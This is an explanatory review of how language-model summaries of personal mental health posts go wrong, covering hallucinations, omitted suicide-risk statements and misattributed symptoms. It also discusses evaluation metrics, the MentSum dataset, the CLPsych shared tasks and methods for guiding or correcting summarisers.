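# Errors in automatic summaries of personal mental health disclosures

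## What a summary of a personal mental health post is and how it can be wrong

A disclosure is a person's written or spoken account of their own mental health, such as a forum post, a message to a friend or a chat with a helpline. It may include a diagnosis, medicines the person has tried, trouble at home or work, and thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Language models, which generate text by predicting likely next words, can condense a disclosure into a few sentences, and a reader who has never met the person may act on those sentences alone. The original text or conversation is called the source. If the summary departs from its source, it can misinform the reader about the person's medication, illness or safety, and the reader usually sees no sign of the error.

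### Who reads the summaries

Researchers mostly intend these summaries for counsellors. In the paper introducing *MentSum*, a collection of Reddit mental health posts, Sotudeh, Goharian and Young (2022) argued that long posts tire counsellors and delay their replies, and that a short summary would give them the main points before they read the details. This assumes the counsellor goes on to read the post. On a busy forum, counsellors may also use summaries to choose which post to open next, so a post with an unremarkable summary may wait longer for a reply.

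Helplines already use automatic summaries. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry*, the developer's account of its helpline software, describes a button that turns a conversation into an editable three-paragraph summary. Counsellors edited some of these summaries but often used them largely unchanged. A counsellor can check the summary against their memory of the conversation they just had, but a supervisor or case manager who opens the record later cannot. They may decide on a follow-up call, a referral or no action based on those three paragraphs.

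*Temporal reasoning for timeline summarisation in social media* (2025) condenses a person's posts on TalkLife, a peer support network, into clinical summaries for therapists. According to its ethics statement, errors could seriously affect decisions about care, and the summaries must not replace a therapist's judgement.

Moderators decide whether a post stays up and whether to send its writer crisis contacts. Reddit already has an AI tool that informs similar decisions. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), the tool compares posts with the intent of a community's rules, and moderators choose whether it sends suspected violations to a review queue or removes them automatically. The tool doesn't write summaries, but a moderator working from a summary would face similar choices while seeing less of the post.

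Care workers and relatives read summaries for more immediate reasons. A care worker might bring one to a handover and change what the next shift watches for. A relative might phone at once, or stop worrying. Many people also end a long Reddit post with their own short summary, called a TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). A writer who has a model generate the TL;DR, or who takes a generated summary to an appointment, vouches for whatever is in it.

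### Faithful summaries, and the ways to be unfaithful

An extractive summary copies passages from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new words. Copying prevents a summary from adding drugs the post never mentioned, but readers can still misunderstand a sentence copied without its context. For example, if a summary includes "She hasn't slept for days" but omits the preceding sentence about the writer's mother, readers may misunderstand who "she" is. Abstractive summaries read more smoothly but leave more room for error.

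A summary is faithful when it states only what the source supports, whether or not the source is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summarisation errors, gives the example of a passage claiming that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. Readers can check a news story against other sources, but they generally have no other source for which tablets a stranger takes, so they can judge a summary of that stranger's post only by its faithfulness to the post.

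A contradiction is a statement in the summary that conflicts with the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls this an intrinsic hallucination, because the model builds the false statement from material in the source. An unsupported addition, or extrinsic hallucination, is a statement that the source neither makes nor implies. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) counts a statement as an addition if a reader can neither support nor refute it from the source. An omission is the loss of something the reader needed, which can happen even when everything in the summary is faithful to the source. Every summary leaves things out, so whether a gap counts as an error depends on who is reading and why.

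Researchers disagree about which inferences count as additions. Maynez and colleagues did not treat information as a hallucination if a reader could infer it from the document. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), which sets rules for scoring notes of medical visits, accepts any "medically reasonable inference that a trained clinician would draw". It always rejects a specific medicine, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the source, and it rejects a diagnosis that the source doesn't state and a clinician couldn't infer from the symptoms. This rule may suit a note that a clinician will check and sign, but it could let a summary of a forum post turn weeks of poor sleep and low mood into "has depression", even if the writer never used that label and no doctor gave it.

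Even specialists disagree about such cases. Bao and colleagues distinguish benign additions, which common knowledge supports and readers accept, from questionable statements, which only some people would call errors. Their annotators, most of them experts in the subject, reached an agreement score of 0.75 (1 is perfect) on clearly consistent and clearly unwanted content. The score fell to 0.58 when questionable statements were added as a separate class.

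Much of the research reports two automatic scores, ROUGE and FactCC. ROUGE, introduced in the 2004 paper *ROUGE*, counts the words and phrases that a generated summary shares with a reference summary by a human writer. It does not compare the summary with the source, so fluent summaries with false names can score well, as Maynez and colleagues showed with news articles. FactCC, which Kryściński, McCann and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), is a trained classifier that estimates the probability that a summary is consistent with its source. They trained it on news sentences that a program had either paraphrased or made false by swapping names, numbers and pronouns or by reversing a negation. Researchers also use a model judge, a language model that finds or scores errors in another model's output.

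### Errors by content

A summary can invent a medicine, swap one for another, misdate a course of treatment, or list a drug as current when the writer has stopped taking it or someone only suggested it. In *Domain-specific Guided Summarization for Mental Health Posts*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2024) give examples from their own system, built on BART, a pre-trained model older than today's chatbots. One writer had gone back to an antidepressant when anxiety returned after six to eight months, and had then taken it for about 18 months. The summary gave the length of the second course as six to eight months, which was the length of the gap before it. Another writer approved of cognitive behavioural therapy but suggested guidance as a good start for anyone who could not afford or find it. The summary described the therapy itself as the good start. Neither error would be obvious to a reader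 who had not seen the original post.

Summaries tend to make diagnoses sound more certain or more current than the original post does. "My doctor thinks it could be bipolar" becomes "has bipolar disorder", a result from an online quiz appears without its source, and an episode from university becomes a present illness. If a case manager copies the summary into a record, later readers will not see the original uncertainty. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) point out in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* that the seriousness of an unwarranted inference depends on the setting. They consider it less serious to guess that two speakers are related than to guess that a patient has diabetes because blood sugar came up in a doctor's office.

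An attribution error assigns a symptom, act or intention to the wrong person. Kryściński and colleagues describe a news article about a woman whose disabled son had spent days alone in the woods. The automatic summary gave her name and age as those of the disabled person. The same error can easily occur with family stories on mental health forums. In another example from Qian and colleagues, the writer described a suicidal father and a mother who would probably leave him. The generated summary had the mother leaving the writer. It also omitted "probably", as did the writer's own TL;DR, which is a reason to be cautious about treating such TL;DRs as the correct answer.

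A risk statement is any statement in a text about suicidal thoughts, intentions, plans or acts, including a denial of them. A summary can overstate the risk by turning a passing thought into a plan, or understate it by turning a plan into "feeling low". It can also omit the statement or change its timing, so that a crisis from years ago seems current or a current crisis seems past. Denials are easy to omit because they can be as short as "I'm not suicidal". Without the denial, someone reading a summary of a bleak post is left unsure whether its writer is suicidal.

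### Why disclosures are hard to condense

Software that reads medical records faces part of the same problem. *ContextD* describes an algorithm called ConText, which determines three properties of each condition in a text: whether the writer negates it, when it applies, and who has it. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* adds a fourth, whether the writer presents the condition as fact, possibility or hypothesis. By default, ConText labels a condition as present, recent and the patient's own unless a nearby trigger phrase, such as "no signs of", changes the label. Human readers probably make similar assumptions. When space is short, a summary can easily lose words like "not", "used to", "maybe" and "my brother's", and readers who see only the clinical term are then likely to think the writer has the condition now.

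In a forum post, these words may also be far from the term they apply to. Sotudeh and colleagues found that the phrases in writers' own TL;DRs come from all parts of the post, whereas news articles put the main facts near the top. They also noted that a single post may report several conditions, past and present.

Posts rarely include dates. *MHINDR* (2025), which describes a system that derives diagnoses from users' posts, reports explicit references to time in only 10.65% of them. In *RSDD-Time*, MacAvaney, Desmet and colleagues (2018) labelled 598 Reddit posts in which people reported a diagnosis of depression, marking whether the condition was still present and how recent the diagnosis was. The programs they tried had difficulty extracting this information. An abstractive summary can seldom leave the timing open, because English verbs need a tense, and "has depression" implies that the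 condition is current even if the post may not have made that clear.

Pronouns add to the difficulty when a story includes a mother, a sister and a female therapist, since "she" could mean any of them. Some evidence comes from a test of chatbot replies rather than summaries. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) compared inquiries after which the model Llama 3.3 left out necessary guidance with similar inquiries that it handled properly. The inquiries it failed on had more ambiguous pronouns (a score of 0.40 against 0.18), more subordinate clauses and more expressions of uncertainty. They were also longer, at about 22 words against 13, though both are far shorter than the average MentSum post, which has 328 words.

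Summaries can also get figures of speech wrong. "This job is killing me" is a complaint, but "I'm done" may be a complaint or a warning. Ferracane and colleagues examined summaries of everyday dialogues by the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the smaller model Alpaca-13B. Some took jokes or sarcasm literally, some put events in the wrong order, and some credited a remark to the wrong speaker. Remarks credited to the wrong speaker made up 58% of the two models' reference errors, compared with 5% of BART's, which were nearly all confused pronouns. GPT-4 made fewer errors overall than the older systems, but about 23% of its summaries still contained one. These rates are for models more than three years old summarizing ordinary small talk.

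### How a likely word fills a gap

A language model writes a summary one word (or piece of a word) at a time. Given the source X and the summary words already in place, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Standard training on pairs of documents and human summaries adjusts the model so as to raise the quantity

log P(Y | X) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, X)

where Y is the human summary and yₜ its word at position t. The effect is to make the words that people wrote more probable. Nothing in the formula checks a word against the source. As Maynez and colleagues put it, this objective does not necessarily reward faithfulness, and a false summary can have a respectable probability. Today's chat models go through further training after this kind of stage, but they still produce text by picking likely continuations.

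Along with the source, the model's training text influences those probabilities. In that text, depression often appears near the names of antidepressants, and a hospital stay near a discharge date. If a post mentions a diagnosis but leaves the treatment vague, a common drug name may be a likely next word even though the writer never gave one.

A single added word can make a summary wrong. In an example that Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* and EHRIntelligence both took from a JAMA article, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a cough, and a language model's summary added "fever". Fever fits with the other symptoms, so the addition could lead a clinician to diagnose pneumonia.

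Ferracane and colleagues call this type of guess a circumstantial inference. In one of their dialogues, two adults argue about who will collect a child from kindergarten. GPT-4 called the child "their son", which neither adult had said. Such guesses made up roughly 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca and 1% of those by BART. Many of them are probably right, which makes the wrong ones hard to spot.

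In 2020, Maynez and colleagues tested much weaker models on news articles and found that over 90% of unsupported additions were false. The models with the most prior training did best because they could sometimes add a correct public fact, such as the year of an election. But general knowledge doesn't include what an anonymous writer was prescribed.

### An invented post and five summaries

The post below is invented.

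> I'm so tired all the time. My GP thinks it might be depression, no idea really. I was on sertraline most of last year and came off it in January, he asked if I'd go back on it and I haven't made up my mind. Mum keeps comparing me to my sister, who has bipolar. Two winters ago I thought about suicide a lot. I don't now, honestly, it's just this job is killing me. What scares me is my sister. Last week she told me she can't see the point of carrying on and I didn't know what to say.

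A faithful summary might read:

> The writer's GP suspects depression. The writer came off sertraline in January and is undecided about restarting. The writer thought about suicide two winters ago but does not now. The writer's sister has bipolar disorder and sees no point in carrying on.

Four faulty summaries differ from it in one sentence each and keep the other three as they stand.

| Altered sentence | Change | Kind of error |
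|---|---|---|
| The writer came off sertraline in January because of side effects and is undecided about restarting. | Four words more | Unsupported addition |
| The writer thought about suicide two winters ago and still does. | New ending | Contradiction |
| The writer has bipolar disorder and sees no point in carrying on. | No sister | Attribution error |
| The writer's sister has bipolar disorder. | Seven words fewer | Omission |

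The writer gave no reason for stopping sertraline. Side effects are a common reason for giving up a medicine, so the guess is natural, but a prescriber who believed it might rule out sertraline and start the writer on something else. A relative might argue against going back to it.

A counsellor who read "and still does" would move the post to the front of the queue, and a moderator might send crisis contacts or alert an emergency service. But the writer has just denied having such thoughts. A careful counsellor may want to ask anyway, since people do not always tell the truth about this, but would ask differently if they knew about the denial.

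If the summary leaves out the sister, the reader checks on the writer and perhaps records the sister's bipolar diagnosis as the writer's. The error raises a false alarm about the writer and also leads the reader to miss a risk to the sister, because nobody asks how she is.

The summary that stops at "bipolar disorder" contains no false statements, but it leaves out what frightened the writer enough to post, and it still looks complete. A counsellor would respond to it with advice about low mood and the decision on medication, and a moderator would move on to the next post.

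ROUGE scores would barely reflect these errors. With the faithful summary as the reference, all four faulty summaries score above 0.9 on ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The summary that attributes the sister's illness to the writer scores highest.

### Missed risk and false alarm

A missed risk can end in a death, and it is hard to notice because the reader of a calm summary has no reason to go back to the post. Ni and colleagues call omission a "silent" failure for a similar reason. They put 2,075 constructed inquiries to Llama 3.3. Of the replies to inquiries about crisis and suicidality, 36.2% lacked needed guidance and 4.3% contained false or fabricated clinical content. Those percentages describe a chatbot's answers, so they don't measure how often summaries omit a writer's own words about danger. They do suggest that checking only for false statements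 would miss most of the failures in the posts where failures are most dangerous.

A false alarm is usually discovered sooner, because somebody acts on it and the person concerned can object, but it still does harm. A counsellor may spend an hour on someone who doesn't need urgent help while another person waits. Someone who wrote about an old crisis may find a frightened parent or a police officer at the door, and may write less openly the next time. Few figures exist for these harms, so comparing the two mistakes is largely a matter of judgement.

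Suppose that responding to a person who is safe does harm F, failing to respond to a person in danger does harm M, and the chance of danger is p. Responding is then better when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M). If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 in 51, or just under 2%. By this reasoning, a summary should keep every hint of risk, however faint.

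This does not mean that a summary should exaggerate the hints, because F grows with the number of false alarms. If summaries present every figure of speech and every old episode as an emergency, responders become slower or begin to discount what they read, and people in real danger wait longer. A reader also has to estimate p from what the summary keeps, and that estimate depends on whose thoughts they are, how long ago they occurred, and whether the writer denies having them now.

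## Experiments that summarise forum posts, including posts about suicide

### MentSum and its human study

Research on summarising mental health posts largely begins with MentSum, a Reddit collection that Sotudeh and colleagues published in 2022. Its reference summaries are the TL;DRs that people wrote for their own posts. The researchers searched 43 mental health forums in a Reddit archive covering 2005 to 2021 for the letters "TL" and "DR" with at most three characters between them, which produced about 42,000 posts with a TL;DR. They removed TL;DRs that repeatedly used the same pair of words and kept only those whose post was between 2 and 13 times as long. The remaining 24,119 posts average 327.5 words, and their TL;DRs average 43.5. The ADHD forum contributed the most posts, followed by the forums for depression and anxiety and by SuicideWatch, where people write about suicidal thoughts.

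The length rule excludes a ten-word TL;DR of a 200-word post as too short, so MentSum's training data lacks some of the bluntest summaries that people in distress write.

Sotudeh and colleagues trained BART on 21,695 of the pairs and tested it on about 1,200 others. Copying a post's first two sentences gave a ROUGE-1 score of only 0.20, because the main facts are scattered through the post. The best program that copied sentences from anywhere in the post scored 0.26, and BART, which writes its own sentences, scored 0.29. A program that was given the TL;DR and picked up to three sentences to match it scored only 0.36, since people seldom repeat their own sentences when they sum up. BART thus scored higher than every copying program that wasn't given the TL;DR, even though copying can't introduce a medicine that the post doesn't mention.

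The researchers knew the limits of ROUGE, so they also had two raters judge the summaries of 100 posts. The raters read each post first with one summary (the author's or BART's, at random) and later with the other, without knowing which was which. They scored each summary from 1 to 5, and a third rater decided when their scores differed by two points or more.

| | BART's summaries | Authors' TL;DRs | Agreement on BART's / authors' |
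|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4.60 | 4.28 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| Informativeness | 3.65 | 3.46 | 0.28 / 0.25 |
| Conciseness | 3.51 | 3.15 | 0.28 / 0.25 |

The agreement figures are Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was so low that a lead of two or three tenths of a point could easily change with different raters. In a last round, the raters saw both summaries side by side and preferred BART's in 59% of cases. That lead is also narrow, since a fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

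The raters scored each summary for fluency (whether it was easy to understand), informativeness (whether it gave the most important information) and conciseness (whether it covered most of that information briefly), but not for faithfulness. An invented diagnosis could raise the scores for informativeness and conciseness, because it looks like important information. The raters had the post in front of them and may have noticed such errors. In the last round they also noted the major facts that each summary captured or missed, but nobody asked them to note facts that a summary had added. The study therefore shows that people found BART's summaries at least as readable and useful as the authors' own, but not how many contained false information.

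### What authors' TL;DRs may teach a model

The raters' notes show that post authors both omit and add information in their own TL;DRs. One person's TL;DR mentioned a diagnosis of anxiety, while BART's summary of the same post also listed generalised anxiety disorder and agoraphobia. Another person wrote in their TL;DR that bottling everything up was making them and the people around them worse, which they never directly said in the post. Sotudeh and colleagues considered this inference important and counted its absence from BART's summary as a weakness.

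Another of their examples is more worrying than they suggest. They praise BART's brief summary of a post, which said the writer had been on medication and seeing a "psych" for some time and was now finally going to a doctor. The writer's own TL;DR said they had seen the psych and then stopped, had felt terrible the year before, and were now seeing a doctor and feeling hopeful. BART's summary is shorter, but it omits the break in treatment and the hope. The paper doesn't print the post, so readers can't tell whether BART dropped these details or the writer left them out of the post. A prescriber would want to know about the break, because someone who has stopped treatment may need different help from someone still receiving it.

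If authors often name only one of three diagnoses in their TL;DRs, or end with a conclusion that isn't in the post, a model trained on those TL;DRs learns to do the same. Authors know their own lives, so their additions are probably true most of the time, but the model can base its additions only on the post. BART learned these habits imperfectly. In one example it listed more of the diagnoses than the author did, and in the other it left out the author's inference. Other researchers have since trained a guided summariser and a corrector on MentSum, and those systems may have learned the same habits from its TL;DRs.

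### References by a trained writer

A trained person can write the reference summaries instead. Nair, Hartung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Summarizing Online Patient Conversations Using Generative Language Models* for posts from breast cancer forums, grouped into 127 collections by symptom or treatment. One of the researchers wrote all 127 references, spending about three and a half hours on each, so the scores reflect one person's view of what matters. The best model they tested was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

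They also cut each collection to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the models. The average collection had 4,199 words, so the models received only a small part of what patients had written in the longer ones. A fact missing from a summary might have been in the part they cut. They scored the summaries with ROUGE and BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words as well as the words themselves. On ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, the full, unsummarised text beat GPT-3.5 because a long text contains more pairs.

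The researchers judged GPT-3.5's summaries accurate and plausible, but their printed examples give some reason to doubt this. The reference for one chemotherapy drug lists hair loss and heart damage as side effects. All three GPT-3.5 summaries omit heart damage and add hearing loss and tinnitus. The added side effects may have come from the patients' posts or from the model's training data, and comparing the summaries with the reference can't show which. The same problem affects the largest series of tests on posts about suicide.

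### Summaries of suicide risk

CLPsych, a yearly workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, runs a competition in which research teams work on the same problem. In 2024 the teams had to summarise evidence of suicide risk. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers chose 125 users who had written 162 posts on Reddit's SuicideWatch forum. Experts had already rated each person's risk as low, moderate or severe. Each team's system received the posts and the rating, and had to copy out the passages that supported the rating and then summarise the evidence in at most 300 tokens.

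This differs from the work of a counsellor or moderator, who doesn't start with an expert's rating. The organisers also excluded users whom the experts had rated as having no risk, so the competition can't show how often a model reports danger in a post that contains none.

Two graduate students in clinical psychology wrote the reference summaries. To score a system, the organisers used a classifier that reads two sentences and estimates the probability that one contradicts the other. Let c(g, s) be that probability for a reference sentence g and a system sentence s, and let G and S be the sets of sentences in the two summaries. The two scores are

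consistency = (1 / |S||G|) Σₛ Σ_g [1 − c(g, s)]

contradiction = (1 / |S|) Σₛ max_g c(g, s)

The consistency score averages over every pair of system and reference sentences. Most pairs are about different things and can't contradict each other, so the score tends to be high. Suppose both summaries have five sentences and one system sentence contradicts one reference sentence, for example by saying the writer has no plan when the reference describes one. The other 24 pairs don't conflict, so consistency is 0.96. The contradiction score, which counts only the strongest contradiction for each system sentence, is 0.2.

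Fourteen teams submitted summaries. Their best entries scored between 0.873 and 0.979 on consistency and between 0.060 and 0.233 on contradiction. A summary that reverses a statement about a suicide plan can still score 0.96 on consistency, which would have placed a team in the middle of the table. Both scores compare the summary with an expert's account of the posts. Neither penalises a summary for leaving the plan out or for adding a medicine that the expert's account doesn't discuss, but both can penalise a true detail that the expert skipped if it seems to conflict with what the expert wrote.

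Consistency fell as the risk level fell. Chim and colleagues suggest that signs of lower risk are subtler, and that protective factors and the absence of risk factors may be harder to describe. If so, the models had most trouble with information that helps a reader avoid a false alarm, such as a denial of current suicidal thoughts or a reason for staying alive.

### Extracting passages before summarising

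*A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models* (Jeon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) describes a serious error and a method for preventing it. The writer of one post recalled a past suicide attempt and wished to "do it" now. The model misread this as a wish to succeed at something, and its summary attributed the person's risk to "self-distrust in achievements".

The summary left out two risk statements, one about a past attempt and one about a present wish. It did include the word "risk", but the model had been given the risk rating along with the post. Without that rating, the summary might have mentioned only a lack of confidence, and a counsellor reading it might have offered encouragement about work or study.

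Jeon and colleagues reduced such errors with a method called extract-then-generate. They first gave the post to MentaLLaMA, a model trained on mental health posts from social media, and told it to act as a psychiatrist. The prompt included the risk rating, examples, and any words in the post that appeared in a dictionary of suicide-related terms. MentaLLaMA copied out phrases that supported the rating. A general-purpose model called SOLAR then wrote several summaries from the posts and these phrases. SOLAR scored each summary from 1 to 10 for agreement with the posts, and the team submitted the highest-scoring one.

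The copied phrases probably help because they give the model the writer's own words about suicide as it starts the summary. A phrase that mentions the attempt also makes it clearer what "it" refers to. Jeon and colleagues report that false content appeared frequently when they left the phrases out, but give only this example and no count. The organisers had withheld the reference summaries, so the team couldn't measure the difference themselves.

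Results from other teams suggest that extraction alone isn't enough. Jeon and colleagues' best entry scored 0.973 on consistency. Three other teams that gave their models extracted passages scored 0.973, 0.934 and 0.901. A team that gave its model the posts and estimates of their emotion and sentiment, but no extracted passages, scored 0.977. These teams used different models and prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of extraction, but a large benefit should have been easier to see.

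The first step, selecting evidence, can also go wrong. Jeon and colleagues found that MentaLLaMA sometimes missed crucial evidence and sometimes presented a writer's praise for the forum as evidence of suicide risk. It tended to select remarks about self-hatred when the prompt named a psychologist, break-ups and isolation when it named a counsellor, and symptoms and a history of abuse when it named a psychiatrist. All of these could matter to a reader, and a summary based on one selection may omit details that another would include.

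Specialised training didn't make the summaries more reliable either. MentaLLaMA tended to insert stock words such as "stuck" and "bother" into its summaries, whatever the post said. SOLAR, acting as judge, chose its own summary over MentaLLaMA's for 93 of the 125 users, but this is weak evidence because a model may favour its own writing. The organisers' scores were nearly the same for both arrangements, at 0.973 with SOLAR alone and 0.970 with both models.

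### Timelines of posts in 2025 and 2026

The next two competitions moved from single posts to timelines, a person's posts in date order. Clinicians have separately judged summaries of TalkLife timelines, but CLPsych used Reddit posts and continued to score summaries automatically. In 2025 teams had to summarise each post and each timeline, describing the states that helped the person cope and those that did harm. Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* that teams had 30 timelines for training and 10 for the test.

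For single posts, the team with the highest consistency scored 0.91, with a contradiction score of 0.53. Contradiction was far higher than in 2024, but the task and the reference summaries had changed, so the increase doesn't show that the models had become worse. The two scores also conflicted more. One team's timeline summaries scored 0.92 on consistency and 0.88 on contradiction, so a typical sentence was compatible with most of the reference but very probably contradicted at least one part of it. Some contradictions are expected when a reference describes both good and bad periods. A sentence about despair in March can appear to contradict one about hope in May even when both are right.

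For summaries of single posts, the organisers also measured whether the passages a system had selected supported its summary. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, but it means little for systems that did not use those passages to write their summaries. The ranking differed considerably from the one for consistency. The team with the highest consistency scored 0.59 on this measure, while the team with the lowest consistency (0.61) shared the top score of 0.81.

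Tseriotou and colleagues found that summaries were more consistent when posts contained more evidence of harmful states, while more evidence of helpful states made almost no difference. The systems that were best at finding passages also scored higher on harmful states (0.71) than on helpful ones (0.59). The researchers suggest that positive experiences are often subtler. A subtle positive detail, such as a mention of calling a friend after a bad night, can matter a great deal to a reader assessing the writer's safety. The scores don't show whether the models dropped such details or misdescribed them.

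In 2026 the summaries had to cover the posts around a change, either a sudden switch in mood or a gradual escalation (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task*). Two teams' results allow a comparison of newer models. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026*, fine-tuned two small Qwen models by training them further on the competition's examples. Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, gave instructions and examples to gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. The organisers' baseline was Llama 3.1 8B with instructions and no examples.

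| System | Consistency (higher is better) | Contradiction (lower is better) | ROUGE-L recall (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.255 |
| Hwang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 0.654 | 0.834 | 0.284 |
| Hwang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.669 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Ziaei Bideh and colleagues, two examples | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.283 |
| Ziaei Bideh and colleagues, summary of summaries | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.244 |
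| Ziaei Bideh and colleagues, predicted labels added | 0.818 | 0.621 | 0.305 |

The fine-tuned models' summaries shared more wording with the expert summaries than the baseline's did, but they also contradicted them more. The models had apparently learned to imitate the style of expert summaries without getting the content right. Hwang and colleagues point to the small amount of training data and to mistakes from earlier steps. The models received experts' labels for each post in training, but labels predicted by other models in the test.

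Ziaei Bideh and colleagues also used predicted labels for the feelings, behaviour, thoughts and wishes in each post and for changes of mood. They got their best result with these labels, in an entry added after the official competition had closed. Their classifier for the psychological labels was the best in the competition, which may explain why labels improved their results but possibly worsened those of Hwang and colleagues.

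Summarising each post and then summarising those summaries made every score worse. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues think the first round discarded details they needed to describe change from one post to the next. In 2025, however, the organisers' baseline improved in consistency on timelines, from 0.88 to 0.94, when the model wrote a short summary first. That model condensed the whole timeline at once, so it could compare the posts before any details were lost. A case manager who asks a model to condense a file of earlier summaries faces the first problem, because the model can't recover a denial or a date that one of them left out.

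All these tests are small, and the 2026 comparison uses posts from ten people. To protect the writers, the 2024 and 2025 organisers prohibited sending posts to outside companies' models, and both 2026 teams kept the data on their own machines. The scores therefore come from models that researchers could run themselves, many of them small. The scores don't measure how often the strongest commercial models make the same mistakes, although a relative or a care worker could easily paste a post into one.

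Another problem with the official ranking was that it averaged each team's places on four measures, two of which reward similarity to the expert's summary. Zhyrko, Lal and colleagues (2026), in *DreamerNLplus*, describe an entry produced by a program that filled a fixed template with labels for the writer's mental states. When they compared it with the other teams' best entries, it had the lowest contradiction score but came last overall, because its wording was unlike the experts'. The team's other entry, from a language model given a few examples, took second place in the official ranking. The template can still repeat a wrong label, and the team acknowledges that it misses nuances of context and emotion.

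## Experiments that guide or correct the summariser

A fixed template leaves a model little room to contradict a post, but it also leaves out whatever the template's designers didn't foresee. The alternative is to let the model write freely, and either guide it beforehand or correct its summary afterwards. Qian and colleagues did both in their 2024 system, which they trained and tested on MentSum. They gave BART extra guidance about which parts of a post matter, then had a second model correct the summary.

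### Guidance from a list of terms

Qian and colleagues built the guidance from lists of mental health terms that Kaiser Permanente, a US health care provider, released in 2011 and 2016. They took the patient-friendly name of each entry, split combined entries, removed duplicates and dropped anything longer than three words, which left 1,068 terms. A program then searched each post for exact matches. One version of the system used only the matching terms as guidance, and another used every sentence that contained one.

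The lists therefore determine what gets emphasis. The US National Library of Medicine's page *Unified Medical Language System® (UMLS®)* describes the 2011 list as a "problem list", which names conditions and complaints, not medicines. In the examples that Qian and colleagues print, anxiety and depression are marked as guiding terms but Prozac is not.

In the invented post about the GP, the sertraline and the sister, the search would find the sentence about possible depression. It would probably miss the sentence about stopping sertraline, and almost certainly miss the sister's remark that she can't see the point of carrying on, which contains no clinical term. Exact matching also doesn't detect who has the condition or whether the writer denies it.

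BART normally has one encoder, the part of the network that turns each word of the post into numbers representing its meaning in context. A decoder then writes the summary from those numbers. Qian and colleagues added a second encoder for the guidance. In each of its layers, the decoder draws on the guidance first and on the post second, so the guidance can affect which parts of the post carry most weight. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

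Σᵢ log P(Y⁽ⁱ⁾ | X⁽ⁱ⁾, g⁽ⁱ⁾; θ) = Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ | y₁⁽ⁱ⁾ … yₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾, X⁽ⁱ⁾, g⁽ⁱ⁾; θ)

where X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th post, g⁽ⁱ⁾ its guidance, Y⁽ⁱ⁾ its TL;DR and yₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ the word at position t. In words, training makes each word of the writer's TL;DR as probable as possible, given the post, the guidance and the words before it.

This differs from ordinary training only in g. Because g comes entirely from the post, it adds emphasis but no facts, much like the copied phrases in extract-then-generate prompting. The formula still doesn't test faithfulness, and the TL;DR remains the target even where its author added something the post doesn't mention. The researchers used ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording, to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

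An earlier system for counselling conversations selected text by meaning instead of exact wording. *Counseling Summarization using Mental Health Knowledge Guided Utterance Filtering* (2022) uses BERTScore to compare each utterance with terms from the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. One item covers thoughts of death or self-harm, so this method has a better chance of catching a remark like the sister's. However, the summariser never sees utterances that the method doesn't select or that a classifier labels as filler. The classifier could easily mislabel a short denial such as "no, nothing like that". Qian and colleagues' system keeps the whole post available to the summariser, so a poor choice of guidance does less damage.

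### A corrector trained on swapped words

The corrector is another copy of BART. It receives a summary Y and the post X, and writes a corrected summary Y′. Its training maximises

Σᵢ log P(Y′⁽ⁱ⁾ | Y⁽ⁱ⁾, X⁽ⁱ⁾; θ)

so that, given a damaged summary and its post, the undamaged summary becomes as probable as possible. This requires thousands of damaged summaries with known corrections, and the researchers manufactured them from the TL;DRs. A program swapped a name, number or date for another of the same type from the post, or swapped a pronoun for another of the same grammatical case. This gave 25,940 training examples.

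Suppose the invented post had the TL;DR "Off sertraline since January, worried about my sister". The program could replace "January" with "last week", or "my" with "her". It could not add "because of side effects", since every name, number and date it inserts comes from the post. The corrector's training data therefore includes contradictions and attribution errors, but no invented medicines or diagnoses.

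The artificial errors that Qian and colleagues used also include no reversed denials. Kryściński and colleagues had included reversed negations in theirs, but Qian and colleagues followed a later recipe from *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (2020). For that paper, Cao, Dong and colleagues examined 100 machine-written news summaries and kept the four most common kinds of error. Leaving out a rare error is reasonable for news but a poor choice for disclosures, because turning "I'm not suicidal" into its opposite is among the worst mistakes a summary can make, even if it rarely happens.

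Cao and colleagues also found that a corrector trained on swaps did poorly on real errors. It restored 62% of 5,780 artificially damaged news summaries to exactly the original wording. On summaries written by various models, it repaired 11 of the 62 that contained real errors (18%). It also changed 39 of the 441 correct summaries and made 5 of those wrong, which is about one new error for every two repairs.

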